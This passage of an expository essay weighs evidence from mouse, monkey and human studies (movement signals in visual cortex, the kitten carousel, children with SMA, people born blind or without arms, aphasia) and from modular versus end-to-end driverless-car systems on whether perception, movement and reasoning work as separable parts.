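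These mice had no task, so perhaps their brains were less engaged. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained 11 mice on a task. A mouse grabbed two handles to start a trial, heard clicks or saw flashes on its left or right, waited a second, and licked the spout on the same side to get water. A camera measured activity through the skull over the whole upper surface of the cortex, while other cameras and sensors tracked the face and body. The team's model used three groups of variables: task events, movements the task required, such as licking, and all other movements. Together they explained 41.2% of the variance in cortical activity.

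| Group of variables | Explained by this group alone | Lost when the team scrambled this group |
|---|---|---|
| Task events | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Required movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The middle column adds up to more than 41.2% because the groups overlap. If a mouse flexes a leg whenever the flashes begin, the model can predict the same activity from either the flashes or the leg movement. The last column counts only what each group predicts that the others can't, and by that measure the unrequired movements account for about six times as much activity as the task. The ranking was the same when the team analyzed more than 13,000 neurons individually.

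This is good evidence that movement signals reach brain areas where textbooks would not have put them, but a share of variance doesn't measure importance, because a smaller signal can still be read alongside a larger one. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, the average response over many trials still mostly reflected the flashes. It is also unclear whether the movement signals are commands to the muscles, copies of those commands, or the feeling of having moved. *Facemap*, which presents software for tracking mouse faces, describes their function as still poorly understood. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed more than 50,000 mouse neurons and found stronger movement signals in areas closer to the muscles.

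### Two signals in the same neurons

Stringer and colleagues also showed mice 32 photographs of things such as cats and mushrooms while the animals kept whisking and sniffing. The same neurons carried information about both the pictures and the movements, which seems like the kind of entanglement that would support the objection.

But two signals can share every neuron and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two neurons fire at the rates

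a = 10 + 2s + m
b = 10 + s − 2m

in spikes per second, where s is 1 for a picture of a cat and 0 for a mushroom, and m is how hard the mouse is whisking. Both neurons respond to both things. A mouse sitting still in front of the cat produces rates of 12 and 11, and if it starts whisking with m = 2 they change to 14 and 7. But 2a + b = 30 + 5s, which is 35 for the cat and 30 for the mushroom whatever the whiskers are doing. A brain area that adds the two rates with these weights gets the picture and none of the movement. Another area could compute a − 2b = 5m − 10 and get the whisking and none of the picture.

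Directions like these are called orthogonal. In the real recordings, Stringer and colleagues found that the picture signals and the movement signals were orthogonal except along one dimension, which was roughly the overall level of activity. A program identifying the photograph from the picture directions was wrong 10.1% of the time. It was wrong 56.8% of the time when it used the movement directions, no better than with directions picked at random. Activity in the movement directions continued much as before when a photograph appeared.

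The separation wasn't complete. The response to a given photograph was larger on some trials than on others, and the team could partly predict its size from the mouse's face (the correlation was 0.61). So movement, or the alertness that goes with it, changed the strength of the visual response. This effect may depend on the kind of movement. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* examined one startle-like fidget in mice watching a screen. The fidget was accompanied by activity in 47% of visual neurons but didn't change their responses to the pictures.

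In Simon's terms, visual cortex and the rest of the mouse interact a lot. Sixteen dimensions of information about the face is far more than a thin interface would carry, and an engineer who copied the mouse would not build a vision module that only sends output. But the objection holds only if visual processing depends on this information, which seems unlikely when visual cortex keeps it so separate from its responses to images. Stringer and colleagues still suggest a use for it. What an animal should do next depends on what it sees, what it is already doing and what it wants, so its brain has to combine these somewhere, and in mice the combining seems to start very early.

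### A choice that is also a movement

Neither experiment required much reasoning. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, used a task that required a small inference. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, recorded with 699 probes that together covered 279 brain areas.

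Mice turned a wheel with their front paws to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the middle. For a few dozen trials in a row, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and then the odds reversed without warning. On some trials the patch was invisible, but a mouse that always chose the likelier side would still be right about 80% of the time. The mice were right on 58.7% of these trials, which is modest but clearly better than chance, so they had formed some expectation of where the patch would be.

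Once the team had accounted for the mouse's choice and expectation, only about 0.5% of all neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second. The signal reached the primary visual cortex after about 42 milliseconds and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the team could read the mouse's coming choice from many more areas, most clearly the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus, but also the primary visual cortex. Signals related to the movement appeared almost everywhere. In a companion paper, Charles Findling and colleagues found signals of the mouse's expectation at every level from the early visual areas to the motor regions.

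The result about choices supports the objection less than it seems to. Mice choose left by turning the wheel one way, so a choice signal in a motor area may only reflect preparation for a paw movement. The choice signal in visual cortex is also hard to interpret. Trained mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials, so a signal that reveals where the patch was will usually reveal the choice too, and the method that found choice signals in so many areas did not correct for this. The expectation is stronger evidence. Nothing on the screen shows the mouse what to expect, so it has to infer this from past trials, which only just counts as reasoning. The expectation is present in areas that a strict pipeline would reserve for processing the image, so in this case some reasoning does enter perception.

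A signal recorded in a brain region may have no effect there. Meshulam and colleagues point out that experimenters in earlier studies sometimes saw little change in behaviour when they silenced regions that seemed to be involved in decisions.

### The same test in monkeys

If every good visual system needs to mix movement with sight, the mixing should also appear in monkeys, whose eyesight is much closer to ours than mice's is. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, repeated the mouse analysis on two macaques. They recorded 900 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the early visual areas while cameras filmed the monkeys' faces and bodies. Like the mice, the monkeys had their heads fixed and fidgeted a lot.

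At first the result looked like a smaller version of the one in mice. But when a monkey moves its eyes or blinks, the image on its retina changes, and visual neurons respond to that change even if movement itself has little effect on them. So the team compared periods when the monkey looked around freely with periods when it kept its eyes on a dot, which let them know what was on its retina. The monkey's movements helped to predict the activity of 67% of the units during free viewing, but only 5% while it looked at the dot, even though the rest of its body kept fidgeting.

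*Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a smaller monkey that was free to walk about. Responses in its primary visual cortex were timed to its shifts of gaze, but largely disappeared when there was nothing to see.

The same artefact probably doesn't explain all the mouse results. Stringer and colleagues made six of their nine main recordings in darkness, where eye movements don't change what the mouse sees, and found no difference between these and the other three. Talluri and colleagues also expect a real difference between the species, because premotor areas send many fibres straight to the primary visual cortex in mice but not in monkeys.

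That fits poorly with the first premise, because monkeys are generally better at reasoning than mice, yet their early visual cortex is less affected by the body's movements. But the study covers only the first few visual areas, and other researchers have found clear effects of fidgeting in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, which is much more involved in planning. So movement and thought do interact somewhere in a monkey's brain, but apparently they don't have to interact in the visual areas where they do in a mouse.

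The same experiment also supports the objection in one respect. When one of the macaques had to attend to one side of the screen, neurons responding to that side became more active, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of fidgeting. Attention of this kind serves the monkey's current goal, so Talluri and colleagues found that perception depends on the monkey's purposes even though movement barely affects it. That fits Kirsh's picture of reasoning that steers the eyes and doesn't fit a one-way pipeline.

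### Planning in the human motor cortex

Researchers have also asked whether areas of the human brain that control movement do something more like thinking. Textbooks show the primary motor cortex as a strip with a map of the body along it, from the foot at the top through the hand to the mouth. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, scanned volunteers' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. They found three regions between the foot, hand and mouth areas that belong to no particular body part. These regions are strongly connected to one another and to a network that helps control action, arousal and the response to errors and pain. They became active when people planned coordinated movements of hands and feet, and when they moved the trunk.

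The team named the system the somato-cognitive action network. By their account, it combines goals, the state of the body and whole-body movement, while the older areas handle fine control of single body parts. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* traces the same network into the thalamus, the striatum and the cerebellum.

A follow-up preprint, *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026), supports the connection with planning. The experiment separated in time the cue telling people which movement to make from the movement itself. The network's response to the cue was 3.4 times its response during the movement. The network may also be involved in epilepsy. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* finds that the brain regions implicated in one family of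 epilepsies line up better with the three gaps than with the foot, hand and mouth areas.

So the strip of cortex that most obviously belongs to movement also contains some planning. The word "cognitive" shouldn't be taken too broadly, though, because preparing to move a hand is very different from planning a holiday, and none of these studies tested the network on a problem unrelated to the body. The layout doesn't clearly favour critics of modules either. Planning and execution share the strip but occupy distinct patches with different connections, which fits the modular view well.

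### Closing a drawer

Language is a better test because understanding a sentence requires no movement. The best-known behavioural evidence that comprehension still involves the motor system comes from *Grounding Language in Action* (2002), by the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak.

In an experiment by Glenberg and Kaschak, volunteers judged whether sentences such as "Close the drawer" made sense. Each volunteer had a box with three buttons in a row, one near the body, one in the middle and one further away. Holding down the middle button displayed the sentence. In one half of the experiment, "yes" was the far button, so volunteers answered by moving their hand away from the body, as they would to close a drawer. In the other half, "yes" was the near button, so they moved their hand toward the body. The experimenters measured how long volunteers took to release the middle button.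 They released it sooner when the movement matched the sentence, even for sentences such as "Liz told you the story", which describe no physical transfer. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and concluded that we understand a sentence partly by simulating the action in it, using the same systems that prepare our own movements.

In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues published a large attempt to repeat the finding. They preregistered it, fixing the procedure and analysis in public before collecting any data, so that nobody could hunt for a favourable result afterwards. None of the 18 participating laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg and Kaschak were coauthors, so it is hard to blame the failure on hostile or careless experimenters.

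The study tested only one version of the procedure, and another version might work. But many people had cited the effect as a clear demonstration that language relies on the motor system, and such an effect should hold up when the experiment is repeated in 18 places. It's reasonable to stop counting it as evidence. The failure doesn't refute the broader idea that the motor system takes part in understanding, because the brain scans in which motor areas respond to words like "kick" don't depend on reaction times.

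### What Pavlov's dog shows

Even if the effect had held up, it would not have shown that the volunteer used her motor system to understand the sentence. She might have understood it in some other way first, and the thought of closing a drawer might then have influenced her movement. The clock stopped only when her hand left the button, so the recorded time included both understanding the sentence and starting to move.

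Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made this argument about the whole field in 2008. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell. Such a dog recognises the bell first, and activity then spreads to the connected systems that control salivation. Recording that activity every time the bell rang would not show that salivating helps the dog recognise the bell. In the same way, hearing "kick" might activate the leg area of the motor cortex because the listener has already understood the word. Mahon and Caramazza proposed that concepts have an abstract core, which sensory and motor information fills out. Without that information, a person would still have the idea of kicking, but it would be less complete.

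Better recordings won't show whether motor activity contributes to understanding, follows from it, or varies with some third thing, such as the listener's alertness, because all three can produce the same correlation. Timing helps a bit, since activity that begins after someone has understood a word can't have helped them understand it. But activity that begins early might still be a fast side effect, and nobody knows to the millisecond when understanding happens.

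To separate the possibilities, an experimenter has to disturb the motor activity, as in any test of premise 2. In people, this can be done with transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the skull that briefly disturbs a small patch of cortex. If the hand area contributes to understanding "grasp", disturbing it should make people slower or less accurate at judging that word. To rule out mere distraction, the experiment should also show that a pulse to the hand area impairs judgments of "grasp" more than "kick", and that a pulse to the leg area does the reverse. People should not answer with the affected hand, because slower movement would look like slower understanding. Glenberg and Kaschak's button responses had the same ambiguity.

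Interventions can also mislead. If disturbing a brain region has no effect, another region may have compensated, as seems to happen when experimenters silence parts of a mouse's brain. And a brief pulse in an adult can't show whether she needed to move to learn the word as a child. Testing that requires studying people and animals who have gone without sight or movement for years, some from birth.

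## Kittens kept from walking, and people born without sight or limbs

If someone who has never walked understands walking as well as anyone else, then walking is neither part of that understanding nor necessary for developing it. Failures are harder to interpret. If an animal that has never moved by itself can't judge depth, moving might be part of judging depth or only the way to learn it. One way to investigate is to let the animal move and see how soon it can judge depth.

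### The kitten carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in darkness until one of each pair was strong enough to pull the other. From then on, each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls and the rest of the day in the dark. Inside the drum, a beam turned on a central pole. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the beam, and the other rode in a small basket at the other end. A mechanism copied the first kitten's movements to the basket, so both kittens passed the same stripes in the same way, but only one was walking.

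A kitten with normal sight puts out its paws when lowered towards a table, and blinks when something approaches its face. Held and Hein tested both reactions. They also used the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had introduced a few years earlier. It is a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just under one half and a similar surface far below the other. The magazine Nautilus lists chickens, rats, lambs and dogs among the animals that generally avoided the deep side.

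In the main group of eight pairs, the walking kittens needed between 9 and 63 hours in the drum. On the cliff, each of them stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials. Their passive partners chose the shallow side only about half the time and didn't put out their paws, although they could follow a moving object with their eyes. The passive kittens passed too after Held and Hein let them run about in a lit room for two days.

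Their recovery suggests that the kittens had only missed some practice and could catch up. But two days is longer than most of the walking kittens had spent in the drum, so the passive kittens had apparently gained nothing from their rides. They may even have been worse off. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which kittens that had first ridden passively needed more hours of active movement to learn the paw response than kittens that had always walked. Held's explanation was that a walking animal learns how each of its own movements changes its view, and that a kitten in the basket could not learn this because its view changed regardless of what its legs did.

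To test whether riding had simply discouraged the kittens from acting on what they saw, Held's group let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, so a general reluctance to act can't explain the result.

Inattention might still explain why passive kittens failed to avoid the deep side, because a kitten may stop looking, or doze, while it is being carried. In 1988 Walk and two colleagues gave passive kittens something to attend to. Some sat in a stationary cart and watched toy cars race round a track, while others could drive their cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Neither group walked, but both learned to avoid the deep side. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. Kittens therefore don't need to walk to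 learn this. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) points out that they may still need to do something, because all these kittens could move their heads and eyes and learn how the view changed when they did.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin also discuss a more basic objection, that the passive kittens may have seen depth perfectly well and lacked only the learned connection between what they saw and how they moved their legs. Either way, the tests required no reasoning, so they show at most how closely perception and movement depend on each other during development.

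Experiments on mice suggest that this dependence changes with age. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that removing a receptor that helps neurons change their connections kept the visual cortex of young mice from properly developing the circuit that combines sight with movement. These mice later had trouble learning to steer by sight. Older mice could learn such a task without the receptor in their visual cortex. Early experience of moving while seeing therefore seems to set up a circuit that later learning can use without rebuilding it.

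In human adults, controlling the movement may make little difference to perception. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested 35 pairs of blindfolded people, seated on either side of a box. One person in each pair slid a bar back and forth while the other's hand rested on it and moved with it. Both felt the same vibrations, which varied with the distance to objects above the bar, and judged which of two objects was wider. The study found no evidence that the people who moved the bar judged better, though some participants said they had used strategies that didn't rely on perceiving space.

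### Babies and heights

Human babies can perceive a drop before they are afraid of it. In 1992 Joseph Campos and colleagues reported that babies who could crawl had a faster heartbeat when someone lowered them towards the deep side of a visual cliff, while babies of the same age who couldn't crawl did not. But early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways, so in 2013 Audun Dahl, Campos and others took babies who couldn't yet crawl and randomly chose some of them to learn to drive a small motorised cart. The drivers became more wary of heights than the others, although they had not crawled. Like Walk's kittens, they apparently needed some control over what they experienced, which the cart gave them.

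Bermejo and colleagues cite Karen Adolph's finding that babies who have learned to avoid risky slopes or stairs while crawling don't automatically avoid them once they walk. The babies have to learn again what they can safely do, which suggests that this kind of perception is closely tied to a particular way of moving.

But some animals don't need the practice. In Gibson and Walk's experiments, chicks avoided the deep side on their first day of life, and lambs did so as soon as they could stand. These animals evolved to be born with an ability that kittens have to learn. A builder might likewise be able to give a system what it would otherwise have to learn from experience.

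### Children who never walked

A child's reasoning tests the objection better than her fear of heights does. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease in which the lack of a protein kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. Symptoms of type 1 begin before six months, and without treatment the child never sits unaided and usually dies before age two. Children with type 2 learn to sit but not to walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk, with difficulty. Drugs that raise the level of the missing protein have been available since 2016.

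*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of people with the disease. The table gives results from some of them. The average score on these intelligence scales is 100, and about 16% of the general population score below 85.

| Children | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1 to 3, untreated | 96 | Mean IQ about 110 |
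| Type 1, untreated | 22 | Median IQ 120, lowest 100 |
| Type 1, untreated, answering by eye movement | 12 | Slower and less accurate than 12 healthy children at matching pictures, letters and numbers |
| Types 2 and 3, nearly all treated | 57 | 83% normal or above, 14% borderline, 3% mildly disabled |
| Type 1, treated, nearly all after symptoms began | 20 | 11 below 85, of whom 9 scored 70 or less; 3 above 115 |

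The milder forms count against the objection. Most of the children with types 2 and 3 had normal intelligence, and two thirds of that group had type 2 and so had never walked. The group's lowest scores were in working memory and processing speed. Children with weaker muscles tended to score lower on processing speed, but this is hard to interpret because tests of processing speed often require quick hand movements.

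Adults with the disease don't show a consistent pattern either. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports that adults with weaker bodies did better on tests of planning and self-control, the opposite of what we'd expect if the objection were right. But 22 untreated adults with type 3 did worse than healthy people on a test of abstract reasoning. People with type 3 do learn to walk, so their lower scores can't be due to never having walked.

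Type 1 is the most severe test, and its results are mixed. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports on untreated children with type 1, the second group in the table. These children also understood grammar about as well as other children. They had survived far longer than most untreated children with type 1, and may have been unusual in other ways. Even so, they show that some children who have never sat up unaided can reason at least as well as the average child.

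Recent studies of treated children are less encouraging. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 children with type 1 between 18 and 30 months old, all treated after their symptoms began. Eighteen scored in the average range for cognition and 14 (44%) scored below it, far more than the expected 16%. This doesn't mean that treatment harms thinking, because treatment keeps alive children who would previously have died too young to be tested. Toddlers also take a very different test from the pattern puzzles the older children solved.

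Gnazzo and colleagues give three possible explanations for the low scores: the missing protein also matters in the brain, the tests may require movements the children can't make, and children who can't explore may learn less. Only the third would support the objection. The third explanation seems to fit Biagi and colleagues' finding that the children's cognitive scores rose with their hand skills (a correlation of 0.65) but had no clear relation to their overall motor function. Handling objects might therefore matter for early thinking even if sitting and walking don't.

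The other two causes could produce the same correlation. Some of the cognitive tasks require reaching for or handling objects, although examiners don't mark a child down for being slow or clumsy. A more severe illness might also affect both the hands and the brain. Early treatment seems to help, but that doesn't show which cause is responsible. In *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy*, six of seven children treated before symptoms appeared had average cognitive scores, and the seventh scored in the low average range. These children also moved better and received the drug sooner, so early treatment could have reduced the effect of any of the three causes.

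### What people born blind know about appearance

In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what 20 people born blind and a group of sighted people knew about how animals look. Participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

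Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the disagreement about colour is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people often infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might work out, for instance, that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, which takes more reasoning than looking at one.

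In 2021 the team found that blind participants understood why things have the colours they do, though they lacked some particular facts. They were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought two cars might well differ. Both also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose.

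Blind people's concepts aren't identical to those of sighted people. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about which birds or mammals are alike than about which places are. Relying less on looks doesn't necessarily make a judgement worse, since experts on animals rely more on behaviour and ecology than sighted city dwellers, who tend to go by looks. The difference fits the milder claim that a creature's body shapes its concepts, but it doesn't support the claim that losing a sense makes reasoning worse.

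The brains of people born blind also develop differently. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the region at the back of the brain that normally handles sight responds to language in people born blind, which may help them understand complicated sentences. We therefore can't infer from how well they reason that sighted people think without using vision. But the region can do quite different work when it receives no signals from the eyes, and a person can reason well without ever having used it to see.

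### Recognising actions one can't perform

According to a theory in vision research, closely related to the one behind the drawer experiment, people recognise what somebody else is doing by unconsciously imitating it in their own motor system. If this is right, people born without arms should be bad at recognising what others do with their arms.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 in eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. These people recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people, despite some variation between individuals. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes an earlier experiment in which a man born without arms looked at drawings of hands and said whether each was a left or a right hand. People usually take longer when the hand is in a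 position that would be awkward to adopt, and researchers had taken this as a sign that they imagine moving their own hand. The man had never had hands, but he was as fast and accurate as other people, and awkward positions slowed him down too.

A later study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, again found that people born without arms recognised mimed actions as efficiently as others, but they did worse when the conditions made recognition difficult. The motor system therefore seems to help people recognise actions only when the task is hard, which is some evidence for premise 2.

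People who can't move their faces provide similar evidence. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people with facial paralysis from birth recognise expressions efficiently. It notes that their vision may have become unusually good to compensate, and that other people may still use their motor systems to recognise expressions. Even so, a few such people are enough to show that recognising expressions doesn't require imitating them.

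People who lose movement as adults provide a separate test of constitutive dependence. In *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury*, people whose legs were paralysed by spinal cord injury recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as people who could walk. Earlier studies had found that people with such injuries were less sensitive to body movements they saw. Losing movement may therefore weaken some kinds of perception, but it didn't abolish them in these cases.

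### Reasoning without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language isn't part of reasoning. Some strokes destroy so much of the brain's language system that the patient can no longer understand or produce sentences, a condition called global aphasia. Some of these patients can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little to sums or logic problems. Some people also speak fluently and grammatically but have serious difficulty with reasoning.

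In a double dissociation, one person loses one ability but keeps another, and a second person shows the reverse pattern. Both cases are needed because one alone could result from damage to a resource that the two abilities share. Suppose language and arithmetic drew on the same pool of brain capacity, and understanding sentences needed 80% of it while arithmetic needed 50%. A patient with 60% left would fail at sentences and succeed at arithmetic, even though both abilities used the same part of the brain. But no amount of damage to that pool would produce a patient who understood sentences and failed at arithmetic. Finding such a patient rules out this explanation and makes it more likely that the two abilities depend on different parts.

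A double dissociation makes separate modules more likely but doesn't prove they exist. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that damage to a computer network trained to read could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words without a module for either. Damage in one place impaired abstract words more, and damage in another impaired concrete words more, because the two places contributed to each kind of word in different amounts. Researchers also look for striking patients, so published cases may exaggerate how cleanly abilities usually separate. Brain scans help here because they don't depend on unusual patients.

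Even if the parts are separate, they may normally exchange a lot of information or only a little, and Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems depends on how much. An adult who can still reason after losing language to a stroke learned to reason while her language was intact. Deaf children whose parents don't sign often take longer than other children to understand that people can hold false beliefs. Access to language may therefore help a child develop this kind of reasoning even if an adult can do it without language.

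Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, rejects the idea that language is for communicating thoughts that already exist. He holds that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues more from aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory than from evidence about patients. Someone with this view could reply that aphasia destroys the means of turning thoughts into words and leaves a deeper language system intact. But if that system remains when a patient can neither understand nor produce a sentence, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Other critics maintain that language is spread widely through the brain, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply to them. If those critics are right, the scans may miss some of the overlap, but the critics would still have to explain the evidence from patients with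 aphasia.

The objection is about perception and movement, so a division between language and reasoning is only indirectly relevant. But language and reasoning also work together constantly, as when people talk about their reasoning. If these two abilities depend on partly separate systems, then working together constantly doesn't prove that abilities can't have separate parts.

### What the subjects still had

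Blindness and SMA leave many of the brain's systems for perception and movement in place. Many people born blind have damaged eyes but a working visual cortex, and SMA mainly damages nerve cells in the spinal cord. These cases are good evidence against the strong form of embodied cognition, at least for ordinary reasoning, because people can think without the affected part of the body. They are weaker evidence against the view that thinking uses the same brain systems as sensing and moving, since a paralysed child may still use her motor cortex to think.

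None of the subjects lacked every sense and every kind of movement. The passive kittens could move their heads and eyes. Children with type 1 SMA could see, hear and feel, and could direct their gaze or call for someone even if they couldn't reach for a toy. People born without arms used their feet, and people born blind could touch, hear and walk about. Even Helen Keller, Turing's example, had touch, could move freely, and could see and hear until she was 19 months old. These people did well without some senses or kinds of movement, but that doesn't show that a mind could develop without any senses or movement at all.

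The people also grew up among others who could do what they couldn't. Somebody handed things to the children who couldn't walk, and blind people learned about colours from people who could see them, as a machine that learns from human writing does.

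## Driverless cars: separate stages against one trained network

Driving is the largest engineering test of whether a machine built in parts performs worse than one trained as a whole, because companies have built cars both ways to do the same job. The cases of blind people and children who never walked can't answer this question, because they show what happens when an integrated system lacks a part.

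### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is approaching a woman who is standing at the kerb and looking at her phone. A traditional modular system handles the scene in four stages. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control works the steering, accelerator and brakes. The woman's entry in the list might read:

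pedestrian, 22 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right, speed 0

A simple predictor assumes everything keeps its current velocity, so it expects her to stay where she is, and the car keeps its speed. A human driver would see the phone and slow down. If she had glanced up at the car instead, the driver would have some reason to think she would wait. The entry is the same in both cases, so even an excellent planner can't tell them apart.

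Engineers could add a field for whether a pedestrian is looking at the road. But they would also need one for a ball rolling out between parked cars, one for a cyclist looking over his shoulder, and so on.

End-to-end training might keep the glance without anyone having to name it. A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures an error L in the final output, such as the distance between the network's path and the one a human driver took, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it. If the image layers have weights w and produce features z, and the planning layers turn z into a path y, then

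∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w.

Suppose the drivers in the training data slow down for people who are looking at their phones. A network that doesn't register phones will predict the wrong speed, and the formula turns that error into a correction to the image layers, which can learn to encode where people are looking. In the modular system, engineers train the perception stage to detect and locate objects, so missing the phone doesn't add to its training error.

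This works only if the recordings contain enough such cases. Each path gives the network only a few numbers to learn from, the phone takes up only a few pixels of the image, and the network could reduce its error in many other ways before learning to notice the phone.

### From ALVINN to NVIDIA's network

Both designs are old. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a small neural network that took a coarse camera image and range-finder readings and output a steering direction. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held challenges for driverless cars in 2004, 2005 and 2007, and the leading cars were built from separate modules. No car finished the first race, through the desert. Stanford's Stanley won the second, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the third, which took place in mock city traffic. Google hired members of both winning teams for the project that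 became Waymo.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA revived the end-to-end approach in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They trained a network to steer from a single front-facing camera, using only the human driver's steering angle as the training signal. The network learned to detect useful features of the road by itself. They expected such systems to perform better eventually, because all the parts adjust to the overall goal.

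A follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), describes five layers designed to extract features and three designed to steer, but notes that training left no clear boundary between the two jobs. The team also added training images that simulated a car off-centre or angled away from the road's direction, because good drivers rarely drift and their recordings contain few examples of recovering.

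NVIDIA's network controlled only the steering. Its success shows that a network can learn to detect road features without labels for them, but following a road takes little prediction or planning, and the network was not trained to predict what a pedestrian would do.

### UniAD keeps the stages

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, tried a design between these two. Their system, UniAD, has separate stages for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting movements, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. The stages pass each other queries instead of a list of boxes. Each query is a set of learned numbers for one road user. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean, so the woman's query could carry something about her posture as well as her position. The team first trained tracking and mapping, then trained all the stages together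 so that errors in planning could change the earlier stages. A recent survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

The team compared several versions on recorded drives. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something, averaged over the next three seconds.

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
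|---|---|---|
| Planner with no intermediate stages | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All five tasks, with separate outputs from shared image features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Connected stages, without occupancy prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five stages connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Connecting the stages more than halved the collision rate compared with separate outputs. But the planner with no intermediate stages also did much worse than the full system. So the results favour joint training while giving no reason to abolish the parts. (None of the versions was a pipeline of independently trained modules, so the table doesn't measure what such a pipeline would lose.)

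Some of the improvement probably comes from a hand-written step that moves the network's proposed path away from areas UniAD predicts will be occupied. In another of the team's comparisons, this step lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, but it also moved the path further from the human driver's. Engineers could write this step only because the occupancy map has a fixed, known meaning, which is an advantage of an explicit interface.

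Slides from Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* project show that the joint training also excluded the encoder, the part that turns camera images into a bird's-eye view. The team froze the encoder during this stage, so if it had already learned to discard the woman's phone while training for tracking and mapping, planning errors could not have corrected this.

A bigger problem is that UniAD was tested on recorded drives, so the car never followed its own plan and small mistakes couldn't build up. Researchers call this open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions determine what it sees next, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD had not gone through one. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reported that a network given no camera images,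 only data on the car's own motion, matched the leading systems on the same kinds of measure. Open-loop tests like these therefore hardly measure perception, and their results are little help in deciding how to connect perception to planning.

*UniTeD* (2026) made a similar comparison on a different benchmark, which simulates each plan for a few seconds. Training perception and planning together again worked better than keeping them separate, which the paper attributes to losing less information and accumulating fewer errors. The evidence for joint training is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from short scenes in which nobody reacts to the car.

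### The simple planner that won

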